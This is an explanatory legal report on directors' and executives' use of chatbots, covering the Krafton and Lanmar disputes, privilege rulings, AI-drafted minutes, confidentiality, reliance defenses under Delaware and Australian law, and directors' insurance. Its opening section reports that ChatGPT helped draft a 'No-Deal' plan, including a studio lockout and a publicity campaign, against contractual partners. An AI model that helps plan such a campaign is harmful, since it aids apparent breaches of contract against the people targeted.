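Kim already resented the earnout and was thinking about firing the three men before the conversations that the court describes. ChatGPT's first answer was unwelcome and broadly right, so this wasn't typical sycophancy, at least at the start. Kim went ahead even though he had heard the same thing from a colleague and ChatGPT, and Park had sent him the clause that gave the studio operational control.

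He later asked what to do if the studio wouldn't agree to a deal, and a chatbot can answer that at length without revisiting whether the company has any right to act. The plan seems to have shaped how Krafton's executives worked. ChatGPT suggested Project X, and Slack messages from the time use the plan's phrase "systematic materials for legal defense".

But some of the campaign may have started without the plan. On 4 June, after talking to Kim, Yoon circulated next steps of his own and a draft announcement telling fans that the game would be late and that the founders had not been involved. The draft is close to ChatGPT's advice to tell the story first, but Yoon may have written it before the "No-Deal" plan existed. Locking a studio out of its store account is also an obvious move for an owner that wants to stop a release.

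ChatGPT probably made the campaign faster and better organized, but it is less likely to have caused it. An aggressive consultant could have written much the same plan. Krafton's lawyers might have objected that the lockout would break the contract, though they helped with the letter of demands. Kim's side of the conversations would be the best evidence, but he admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats, including the one about canceling the earnout.

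### Three directors in Canberra

In the Australian case, the chatbot got the law wrong. Lanmar, a defense consulting firm in Canberra with about 40 employees, had three directors: Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor. Each controlled a company that owned a third of Lanmar's shares. Landes' company, WLLHLL Holdings, sued the other two directors and their companies. The New South Wales Supreme Court decided the case on 10 July 2026 as *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*.

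In early 2025, while Lanmar was preparing a bid for a large navy contract, Drebber and O'Connor became unhappy with how much Landes contributed. One of their text messages called him "a complete dud", and another said that he needed to go. Cole and Cooper recount in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* that Drebber and O'Connor then asked ChatGPT how to deal with him. It produced a document called "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an underperforming employee, although he was a director whose company owned a third of the business. The document set out a staff-management procedure that ended with Landes as a passive shareholder. Some of its steps, such as moving business to companies that did not include him, could have breached the two directors' duties.

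The two men presented the plan to Landes at a meeting. According to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, he replied in writing that he was a director, not staff, but they carried on. Over the following months they hired people without him, kept him out of the navy bid and told the company's bank not to speak to him. They also outvoted him on resolutions to defer dividends and bonuses.

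Australian courts can intervene when those who control a company treat a shareholder unfairly, which the law calls oppression. Shutting an owner out of management can be oppressive if the other owners don't make a reasonable offer for that owner's shares. Drebber and O'Connor made no offers until December 2025. Those offers would have required Landes to give up his shares and his seat at once and wait for payment in installments. The court found this unreasonable, and it also found that withholding the dividends was oppressive. It accepted that the two men may have genuinely believed Landes was underperforming.

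Justice Ashley Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and that the pair's research "did not extend to taking legal advice". The Lawyer Mag quotes these remarks from a report in *The Australian*.

Drebber and O'Connor had set out to remove Landes as an owner, and Landes wanted them to buy him out. The judge rejected both sides' valuations, which left him without a price for a buyout, so he appointed a receiver to sell all the shares together. All three owners will therefore lose their shares.

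Cole and Cooper, who work for a law firm, call the decision to treat Landes as an employee the "ultimate catalyst" for the dispute. That seems too strong, because the text messages show the other two already wanted him out, and Lawyerly reports only that they relied "in part" on ChatGPT's advice. The chatbot's mistake mattered in a narrower way. An employer doesn't have to buy anything from a poor performer to remove him, so a plan based on employment law would not have led the directors to make Landes a fair and early offer for his shares, which might have made the exclusion lawful. A competent company lawyer would probably have suggested such an offer in the first meeting.

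Checking the document's facts would not have helped either, because it applied the wrong type of law. Landes pointed this out, but the two directors had little reason to trust his view of his own removal.

### Why two cases can't give a failure rate

For a case like these to become public, the decision has to go badly, and someone has to be hurt enough to sue and rich enough to keep going. The chats then have to survive and come out in evidence. Finally, the case has to reach a judgment in which the judge mentions them. Suppose that one in ten bad decisions made with a chatbot leads to a lawsuit, that one in twenty of those lawsuits reaches judgment, and that the chats come out in half of the judgments:

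0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025

At those proportions, we would expect about 800 bad decisions to produce two published cases. The proportions are invented, and other plausible ones could put the number of bad decisions at 50 or 10,000. Even an exact number would not let us calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many executives asked a chatbot about a similar dispute and got good advice. Some of them may have made a payment after a chatbot told them it was difficult to cancel.

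The cases are also unrepresentative because both are about pushing people out, and those people knew what had happened and had money at stake. When a chatbot's advice contributes to a poor acquisition, the shareholders may never learn that anyone consulted it. Courts will therefore see far more cases about plans against colleagues than about bad strategy advice, even if bad strategy advice costs companies more.

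### Chats as evidence

Lawyers in a US civil case can demand the other side's relevant documents through a process called discovery, and courts treat a chatbot log much like an email. Dhanawade and colleagues warn that the log may give the opponent an unusual view of a person's motives. People often type half-formed plans into a chatbot as if nobody else will read them, though they tend to take more care when writing to colleagues.

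A company can delete chats on a regular schedule, as many do with email, but once it has good reason to expect a lawsuit, it must stop deleting anything relevant. In Delaware, if someone destroys such records recklessly or on purpose, the court may presume that they were unfavorable. Kim asked ChatGPT about the earnout on the same day Park warned him of a lawsuit, so he would have had trouble arguing later that he didn't expect one.

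Deleting the chats hid little of what ChatGPT had told Kim. He had repeated its first answer to Park on Slack and sent the "No-Deal" plan to Yoon, so the court knew about both. The main gap in the court's account is what Kim typed. The deleted messages might have helped or hurt him if they showed that he had asked for lawful options or that ChatGPT had warned him about breaching the contract, but nobody can check now.

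The vendor may also have a copy. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered it to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts and lasted until late September. Users had no part in the lawsuit and could do nothing about the order.

A company can suspend deletion in its own AI tool with one setting, but not in a director's private account, and Deloitte's survey suggests it may not know that the account exists. In a lawsuit, the company's lawyers have to ask each director whether they used a private account for board work, and any director who did may have to let the lawyers search it.

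### Does privilege cover a chatbot?

Legal privilege applies only if the communication with the lawyer was confidential. US courts have a separate work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on the strength of a claim.

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product rule protected reports a defendant had written with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a former finance executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to write reports about his possible defense, and later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff held that the reports were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The terms of the consumer service allowed Anthropic to collect what users typed and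 disclose it to others, including the authorities. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. The reports also did not qualify as work product, because the lawyers had not asked for them.

A court in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself in a suit against her former employer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court refused to make her hand over that material. It reasoned that a person loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, and that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person.

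The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who were not involved in his chatbot use. But Rakoff treated typing something into a chatbot as telling a third party, while the Michigan court treated it more like using a word processor. Neither decision binds other courts, and Dhanawade and colleagues describe the law as developing rapidly.

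The disagreement makes little difference for most board work. Suppose the chief executive of Harrow Pumps asks a chatbot whether Binh Valve's largest customer can cancel its contract. No lawyer is involved and nobody is preparing for a lawsuit, so neither rule is likely to protect the conversation, even if she uses the company's most secure tool. The claim to protection is much stronger if Harrow's lawyers tell her to use a company tool with strict confidentiality terms to help them give advice, and Rakoff left open the possibility that such a conversation could be protected.

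Pasting a lawyer's advice into a chatbot may be riskier than asking the chatbot for legal advice. If a director uploads the lawyers' memo on the Binh deal to a consumer tool to get a simpler version, an opponent could argue that the company has given up privilege in the memo, and Rakoff's reasoning supports that argument. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal said in an immigration case that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT, unlike a closed one such as Microsoft Copilot, places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The comparison with publication is technically wrong, since other users can't read the upload, but it would be risky for a director to rely on an appeal court to reject it.

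### Minutes written by software

Board minutes are supposed to be short. They record what the board decided, the main reasons and usually any formal dissent, and directors approve them at a later meeting. Software that drafts minutes typically starts by recording and transcribing the whole meeting, so the board may end up with a recording, a transcript and one or more drafts as well as the approved minutes. An opponent in a lawsuit can ask for all of them.

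The transcript can help or hurt the directors. If the draft leaves out a Harrow director's doubts about Binh's big customer, the transcript could prove that the board did discuss the subject. It could also preserve a careless joke about the customer, or show that the board spent four minutes on the deal. It may also name the wrong speaker. If the board's lawyer gave advice during the meeting, that advice is in the same file as the rest of the discussion, and someone has to separate it before the file goes to an opponent.

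Many boards will therefore want to delete the recording and transcript once they have approved the minutes. This is reasonable if the board does it after every meeting and stops when a dispute looks likely. A board that deletes only the transcript of a difficult meeting will have trouble explaining why. Directors also need to correct the draft minutes while they still remember the meeting, because once the transcript is gone, the minutes may be the only record of what they considered.

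In Delaware, good minutes can also help a company avoid having to hand chatbot transcripts to shareholders. Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, but since 2025 the law has mostly limited them to formal records such as minutes and board papers. If a company has no proper minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent, and a chatbot transcript would be an obvious candidate.

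A judge may also notice that software wrote a document. At Lanmar, Justice Black suspected that O'Connor had used ChatGPT to draft a resolution, according to The Lawyer Mag, partly because it referred to a director as "he or she" when all three directors were men. The wording itself did no harm, but a resolution should show that directors thought about their own company, and generic text makes that harder to believe. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* reports that another Australian judge, in *ASIC v Bekier*, said any use of AI by boards should be "controlled and transparent".

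### Board papers in consumer tools

When a director pastes a board paper into a consumer chatbot, a copy goes to the vendor's servers. The vendor may keep it, let staff review it for safety or, on some plans, use it to train later models.

When a director gives a chatbot a confidential board paper, the existence of another copy is a greater risk than the model revealing its contents to a competitor. Models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so they are unlikely to reproduce a single board paper word for word. But someone could break into the director's account, a court could order the vendor to keep the file, or the director could share the conversation by mistake. In summer 2025, some ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches because users had ticked a box that made their shared chats discoverable. OpenAI withdrew the feature within days of the first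 reports.

A company can suffer legally even if no outsider reads the paper. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a competitor accused of stealing Harrow's pump design could point out that directors had been uploading it to consumer accounts. Harrow will also have had to promise confidentiality before inspecting Binh's files. If the agreement limits who may receive the files and does not mention AI vendors, uploading them could break it. Binh would then have a claim against Harrow, or at least a reason to raise the price.

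Listed companies have a further problem with inside information, meaning facts that are not public and would probably move the share price, such as an unannounced takeover. European and British rules forbid people to disclose such information except in the normal course of their work, and companies must keep a list of those who have access to it. It is unclear whether sending a file to an AI vendor's servers counts as disclosure when no employee reads it. If a member of the vendor's staff reviews the conversation and buys shares, the company will have an insider who is not on its list.

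A company's own tool reduces most of these risks, but it does not make the conversations privileged or keep them out of discovery. If Kim had used the most secure corporate version of ChatGPT, Krafton would probably have had to hand over the same plan, along with the questions he deleted.

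## What do directors' duties require when they rely on AI?

The sellers in the Krafton case sued over a contract, and Landes sued over mistreatment as a shareholder. Neither court had to decide whether directors who follow a chatbot's advice breach the duties they owe their own company. Judges and legislatures developed those duties long before AI, and courts will probably apply them with little change.

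Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to be reasonably informed and to act with reasonable care and diligence. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In Delaware, where most large US public companies are incorporated, the duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight.

Courts rarely judge whether a business decision was good. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, and a shareholder who sues has to show otherwise. If the directors of Harrow Pumps questioned an AI-written sales forecast and then bought Binh Valve anyway, the rule would protect them even if the forecast turned out badly wrong.

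The protection depends on how the board informed itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and neither he nor they had read the merger agreement. A board that approved an acquisition after reading only a one-page AI summary that no one had checked would look much like Trans Union's.

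Delaware directors seldom pay damages for breaching their duty of care. A plaintiff has to prove gross negligence, and since 1986 companies have been able to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from those damages. The clause can't cover disloyalty or bad faith.

AI changes the duty of loyalty less, though it could help a director disguise a breach. A director with a hidden stake in Binh might ask a chatbot for the best case for buying it and circulate the answer as neutral research. He would be disloyal even if the answer were factually correct. If the board uses a tool that favors the tool's vendor and no director knows, nobody has been disloyal, but a court might ask how carefully the company chose the tool.

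In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher (2024) asks whether AI radically changes this area of law or is just another tool. When a board uses AI for research and summaries, it is probably just another tool. The question is harder when a board adopts an AI system's recommendation and can't give its own reasons for doing so.

### Is an AI system an expert under section 141(e)?

Directors can't check everything themselves, so Delaware gives them a reliance defense. Under section 141(e) of *Title 8* of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements that its officers, employees or board committees present to the company. They may also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was selected with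 reasonable care on the company's behalf.

Applied to three kinds of adviser, the wording gives these results:

| What section 141(e) requires | Investment bank hired by the company | The company's AI tool | A director's private chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is an officer, employee, committee or other person | Yes | No, unless a person adopts the output | No |
| The source presents the material to the company | Yes | Only if someone puts the output before the board | No, only the director sees it |
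| An outside source has relevant expertise, as far as the director can reasonably tell | Usually | There is no person to assess | There is no person to assess |
| Someone chose the outside source carefully for the company | Usually | Perhaps, but the test is about choosing a person | No, the director chose it |

An article on Mondaq also concludes that a board can rely on AI only through the people who use and validate it, because AI can't exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility as the law contemplates.

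The vendor is presumably a "person" under the same statute, which requires every director to be a "natural person" and so seems to use the plain word "person" to include companies such as banks and law firms. But a vendor that sells access to a model doesn't normally offer an opinion on whether Harrow should buy Binh. A vendor that delivered a finished valuation and took responsibility for it would have a better claim to be an expert, because it would be doing a consultant's job.

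The reference to company records helps only a little. A director who reads a 2019 board paper that an AI tool found is relying on a record, but a director who reads only the tool's paraphrase of it probably isn't.

The statute's conditions about expertise and careful selection apply only to outsiders. Directors therefore seem to be protected when they rely on AI text that a Harrow employee has put in a board paper, because they are then relying on the employee. They still need good faith, which would be hard to claim if they knew that the employee had pasted in the output without reading it. In *Van Gorkom*, the court refused to treat the chief executive's talk as a report that directors could rely on, because he knew so little about the agreement. An employee who can't explain an AI-written forecast is in much the same position.

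The scope of the defense is less settled. *Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes it as a defense in duty-of-care cases. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that it should also protect directors with a personal interest in the decision. The wording of Section 141(e) covers only directors and members of board committees. A chief executive who follows a chatbot's plan while running the company, as Krafton's did, is acting as an officer rather than a director.

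### When AI does the monitoring

Delaware's duty of oversight is known as the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks, or if they have a system and consciously ignore what it reveals. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith. A company's charter can shield directors from paying damages for ordinary negligence, but not for acting in bad faith.

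Two recent cases show that the outcome of a claim against directors depends heavily on whether the board had an oversight system. In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing jet in flight. On 13 August 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Boeing's directors had failed in their oversight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) recounts that the board had overhauled its safety oversight and created a safety committee after two earlier crashes. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that a shareholder must allege fairly extreme facts to survive a motion to dismiss.

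Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, reports that in September 2025 the court let most of the claims against the drugmaker's former directors and officers proceed. The plaintiff alleged that they had failed to set up and maintain systems to oversee compliance with drug regulations, a central risk for the company.

Many companies now use AI for this monitoring, to look for fraud, screen transactions or filter internal complaints. Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the legal standard stays the same. Directors don't have to understand how the model works, but they must make a good-faith effort to have it tested and supervised. If the model misses a problem and nobody had reason to doubt the model, the directors have not consciously ignored anything.

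Signs that the monitoring itself is failing can put directors on notice, however. Suppose a tool at Harrow flags 40 suspicious payments a month, but only 4 a month after a software update. There may be fewer suspicious payments, or the tool may be missing them. If the board hears about the drop and orders a test on old cases, it has made an effort, even if the test gives a misleading result. A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if the board ignored both the drop and a whistleblower's complaint about payments to a sales agent.

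According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), such an effort typically involves a manager responsible for the system, regular reports to the board, periodic reviews of how well the system works, and a way to escalate problems. Section 141(e) may give little protection to a board that approves a tool once and never revisits the decision.

Matera also expects AI to leave richer records for courts to examine. A log could show exactly when the alerts fell, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that directors knew and chose to do nothing. This remains a prediction, since no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

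### Star Entertainment's executives and directors

*ASIC v Bekier* was the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, sued former leaders of the casino company Star Entertainment over their handling of money-laundering risks. The defendants at trial were Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary, and seven non-executive directors. Two other executives had already admitted breaches.

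Suncity was Star's largest junket, a business that brings high-spending gamblers to a casino. Star kept dealing with Suncity and gave it an exclusive gaming room despite reports of criminal links. Star's turnover from Suncity was about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. Between 2013 and 2019, Star's customers obtained more than A$900 million with China UnionPay cards, whose issuer prohibited their use for gambling. Star gave its bank misleading statements that disguised this use.

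On 5 March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Bekier and Martin had breached their duty of care and diligence. Bekier had received a KPMG report on serious weaknesses in Star's controls, an internal email about "unacceptable" risk and a warning that Star may have misled the bank. A&O Shearman's *ASIC v. Bekier* notes that the court treated him as knowing the contents of information forwarded to him with only "FYI". Three of his four breaches were failures to inform the board.

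Martin argued that she attended board meetings only as company secretary, and that as general counsel she reported to the chief executive. The judge refused to divide her duties that way. In June he fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). He fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years.

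All seven non-executive directors in the Star case escaped liability. Directors may rely on what management tells them without checking it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, facts that make doing so unreasonable. JD Supra's *The Star Decision* explains that the non-executives received only a summary of the KPMG findings, which did not detail the weaknesses and included an assurance that management had agreed on actions for each recommendation. A lengthy 2019 board paper about the gaming room referred only subtly to compliance "concerns".

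ASIC had argued both that the executives kept the board uninformed and that the directors should have seen the problem from what they received. Seah and Marazita report in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* that Lee criticized the tension between these arguments. ASIC later decided not to appeal the dismissal.

LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, says the directors escaped narrowly. The minutes showed little sustained questioning of management, but because they were thin, ASIC couldn't prove what the directors had known or discussed. The court rejected the directors' business judgment defense because Australia's rule protects decisions rather than neglect, and the minutes recorded no positive decision on the matter.

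### What Justice Lee said about AI

None of these findings depended on AI. Lee's remarks about AI were obiter, meaning they were not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts.

He made them while discussing the size of board packs, which he called "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps". AICD's *AI and board reporting* summarizes his explanation that the packs have grown because they protect the people who prepare them from criticism as well as informing the board. Directors then read what seems central, skim the rest and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee had some sympathy for them but didn't accept volume as an excuse, because boards can and must control what they receive.

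He saw nothing "inherently objectionable" in using AI to get through the material, provided that boards adopt policies for it rather than tolerate private use. He also wanted management to be open about using AI to prepare the packs. But Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reports that he did not accept an AI summary as a replacement for careful reading, and that he thought misdirected AI may increase a director's legal exposure. He also said that directors should receive papers they can digest without AI, so a company can't send them 900 pages and rely on a chatbot to make the volume manageable.

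Maddocks suggests that Lee insists on human judgment partly because AI is weak at reasoning. That reason would weaken as models improve. But if Clayton Utz is right to read the judgment as making the duty personal and non-delegable, even a much better model would not relieve directors of it.

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, endorsed Lee's call for policies in a lecture that May. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) also examines section 189 of the Corporations Act, Australia's equivalent of the reliance defense. The section treats a director's reliance on employees, professional advisers, experts or fellow directors as reasonable unless someone proves otherwise, but the director must first make an "independent assessment" of the advice. Bell reads "expert" as meaning a person, and doubts that directors can independently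 assess AI output when they don't know the data or reasoning behind it.

The second doubt may be overstated. A director can check a banker's figures even though she can't observe the banker's thinking, and she can similarly compare an AI system's answer with the contract it cites. A forecast that comes with no sources or workings would be much harder to assess.

Australian law also lets directors delegate powers, but only to a person. Lander & Rogers asks whether, when an employee uses AI for a delegated task, directors must have reason to believe that the employee is competent at using AI as well as at the task itself. Bell suggests that boards should require management to disclose how it used AI to prepare a paper, how it verified the output and whether it considers the result reliable.

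A director who simply adopts an AI recommendation may also fail to qualify for the protection of the business judgment rule. In Australia, the rule requires the director to rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. An earlier case held that some arguable reasoning must support the belief, even if it is unconvincing. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who just copied the AI's answer would meet this requirement.

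### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so they can take advice from AI but must make up their own minds. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence, and holds directors with special expertise to a higher standard. The Act has no close equivalent of Delaware's section 141(e), though a court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

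In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), an English judge held that a director breaches his duty if he lets a dominant colleague "bamboozle" him into abandoning his responsibilities entirely. Bell thinks AI could have the same effect because it appears self-confident.

In the European Union, directors' duties come mostly from national law. The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that the Act will affect how courts judge them. The Act requires documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and lending, and judges may come to expect similar care from directors who rely on AI.

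Montagnani and Passador think courts defer to directors because the decisions are mainly the directors' own. On this view, deference remains justified when AI informs directors' judgment but not when it replaces it. They also warn that boards could come to treat the required paperwork as a formality. A board could have a complete file on its AI tool and still not have thought about an acquisition it approves. A tool that only summarizes board papers is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act, so the strictest rules would probably not apply to it.

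Section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act protects a business decision if the director could reasonably believe that it rested on adequate information and served the company. But German law is stricter than Delaware's in that a director sued by the company must prove that he acted with proper care. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also set conditions for relying on legal advice. The adviser must be independent and qualified, and the directors must supply all the relevant facts and check that the advice is plausible. A director who accepted a chatbot's legal answer without having anyone qualified review it would fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

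### Could failing to use AI become a breach?

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves reasonably, and what is reasonable depends partly on what information they can get. Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, expects courts increasingly to ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have added value. Florian Möslein suggests that the duty to be informed may grow into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Bell partly agrees. He thinks that when a decision involves large volumes of data, directors may benefit from asking whether they have consulted appropriate AI programs to check their view.

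Courts have required new technology before. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The comparison works best for due diligence, where people can check AI's answers against the files, and poorly for choosing between strategies, where tests of AI judgment are much less encouraging. Any duty to use AI would therefore probably apply first to document searches, and to the executives and lawyers who run them rather than to non-executive directors.

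Bell's main objection to a duty to use AI is that a board needs "sufficient and reliable information" rather than everything a computer could find. Boards often have to decide quickly. A Delaware judge wrote in 1989 that deciding how much information to gather is itself a business judgment, and one that courts are badly placed to review. Such a duty would also be hard to define, since models differ greatly in how often their answers are guesses, and a sensible choice of model may be outdated within six months.

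Hindsight makes the problem worse because, after the Binh deal failed, a plaintiff could give the old board pack to a newer model, ask about customers' rights to cancel, and get the answer in seconds. This would show little about what an older tool would have found when a director asked for a general summary. A fair test would use the model and the kind of prompt that the director could reasonably have used at the time.

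*ASIC v Bekier* is also an obstacle to claims that directors should have used AI. Parts of ASIC's case against the chief executive failed because they relied on a chain of hypothetical steps, in which a reasonable person would have inquired further, learned something new and then acted on it. Such a claim could easily take the same form. It would be stronger if the papers the directors received already contained the relevant warning.

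Some directors could be at fault whether they rely on AI or refuse to use it. Locke and Bird, also cited by Bell, worry that directors who refuse AI because they can't independently judge its output may be failing to act in the company's best interests. If the law pushed every board toward the same few models, boards could also become more likely to make the same mistakes.

Such a duty seems unlikely to emerge in Delaware, because plaintiffs must prove gross negligence and many charters rule out damages. It is more plausible in Australia, because the regulator there can seek penalties for ordinary carelessness. Australia's disclosure rules might also raise expectations indirectly. In 2022 an appeal court held that a listed company may count as aware of an opinion it never formed, if it should reasonably have formed that opinion from the facts it knew. Part of the test is whether the company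 had reasonable information systems, and AI could change what people consider reasonable.

### A warning on page 212

Suppose Harrow's pack for the Binh deal is 300 pages long. Page 212 quotes the clause that lets Binh's largest customer cancel if the company changes hands. A one-page AI summary leaves the clause out. Marsh, a non-executive director, reads only the summary and votes for the deal. The customer cancels, and Harrow loses most of what it paid.

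If Harrow is a Delaware company, a court would consider how the board as a whole informed itself. Two directors read the entire pack. If they raised the clause and the board discussed it, Marsh would have heard the warning at the meeting, and the business judgment rule would probably protect the decision.

If nobody raised it, Marsh's defense under section 141(e) depends on where the summary came from. He has a good argument if the company secretary checked the summary and presented it to the board, because he would then have relied on an employee. His argument is weaker if the board portal produced it automatically and he knew that nobody had checked it. If he made it at home with his own chatbot, the section's wording does not protect him for relying on it. He would still probably pay no damages if Harrow's charter has the usual clause, unless the plaintiff could prove bad faith. A message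 in which Marsh boasted that he had stopped reading board papers would help the plaintiff a good deal.

Marsh would be at greater legal risk in Australia. The length of a board pack does not excuse a director's failure to read it, and a director who reads only a summary has hardly made an independent assessment. Star's directors also relied on a summary that left out the important part, but management wrote theirs. They also did not receive the detailed findings, whereas Marsh had the omitted information on page 212 of his pack.

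ASIC would still have to show that a careful director would have seen the danger. If page 212 quoted the clause without comment, Marsh could argue that the clause was no clearer than the "concerns" in Star's board paper. That argument would fail if the clause appeared under the heading "Largest customer may cancel". His liability could therefore depend as much on how management presented the clause as on his use of AI.

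Marsh's chat history would be evidence of diligence if he had asked the same tool for every contract that Binh's sale could end, read the pages it listed and questioned management about them. The chief executive and general counsel may face more legal risk than he does. If either knew about the clause and let the summary go to the board without it, they would be in much the same position as Bekier and Martin.

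## Who is accountable when an AI system shapes or casts a vote?

AI advice leaves an accountability gap when it causes harm and nobody can make the people who could have prevented it pay, explain themselves, or give up their jobs. A loss can go uncompensated without such a gap, because the business judgment rule is meant to protect directors who make honest, informed mistakes. A more useful test is whether anyone avoids accountability they would have faced if a human had given the same advice.

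### Following one recommendation

Suppose Harrow Pumps is a Delaware company whose chief executive's office buys an AI tool for the board at $30,000 a year. The tool recommends buying Binh Valve and describes Binh's dependence on one customer as manageable. The board approves the purchase, the customer leaves, and Harrow loses $40 million.

The directors cast the votes, but the usual charter clause would spare them damages for carelessness. Shareholders could still vote them out.

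The executive who supplied the tool is more exposed. Officers owe the company the same duties as directors, but Delaware's reliance defense doesn't cover them. Since 2022 a charter can protect senior officers, as well as directors, from damages for carelessness, but officers are protected only when shareholders sue over their own losses. In a failed acquisition the company has lost the money, so shareholders would normally sue on its behalf, and the protection wouldn't apply. The shareholders would still have to prove gross negligence. Choosing a well-known tool after a sensible trial wouldn't come close to that, though hiding a failed trial from the board might.

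Harrow is mainly the victim, but it would be accountable to outsiders if it passed the tool's mistakes on to them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Harrow would have to seek to recover its own $40 million from the vendor.

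### What the vendor owes

OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required users to check output before relying on it and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A director with a $20-a-month subscription could therefore recover at most $240. OpenAI's business terms also capped liability at 12 months' fees. If Harrow's vendor has similar terms, Harrow could recover at most $30,000, or 0.075 percent of its loss. It would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is hard when the contract never promised good advice.

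Caps like these are normal for software, and no sensible vendor would insure a $40 million decision for $30,000. Investment banks also protect themselves by contract, but usually not against their own gross negligence, so a reckless bank can lose far more than its fee.

Vendors accept some risks when enough customers insist. Several large ones promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, by Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, also mentions a Munich Re policy that insures an AI provider's performance guarantee. Such a guarantee could work for a tool that reads contracts, since the parties can agree on an error rate, but it is harder to see what anyone would guarantee about advice to buy Binh.

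New European rules won't help Harrow much, because they don't cover a company's losses from a bad acquisition. From 9 December 2026, they will treat software as a product and let individuals claim compensation from its maker for harm such as injury and damaged property.

### Will the directors' insurance pay?

Companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs (indemnification) and buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. In Delaware, when shareholders sue a director on the company's behalf, the company can pay for the director's defense but not the damages, because it would be paying itself. Directors therefore need the insurance most when they lose such a case or when the company has run out of money.

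When Irvin and colleagues wrote in about 2023, insurers had no widely used exclusion for claims about a board's reliance on AI. Some have since drafted one. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) quotes proposed "absolute" exclusions for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced an absolute exclusion. Insurers can now add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, but those policies are separate from directors and officers (D&O) insurance.

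Because of the word "alleged", the insurer might deny coverage to all eight of Harrow's directors, including the two who read the whole pack, if a plaintiff's lawyer mentions that Marsh, one of the non-executives, used a chatbot. The quoted words also don't limit the exclusion to the board's own use, so a growth forecast that a consultant took from a chatbot might trigger it. Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, though, and may resist applying this one so broadly.

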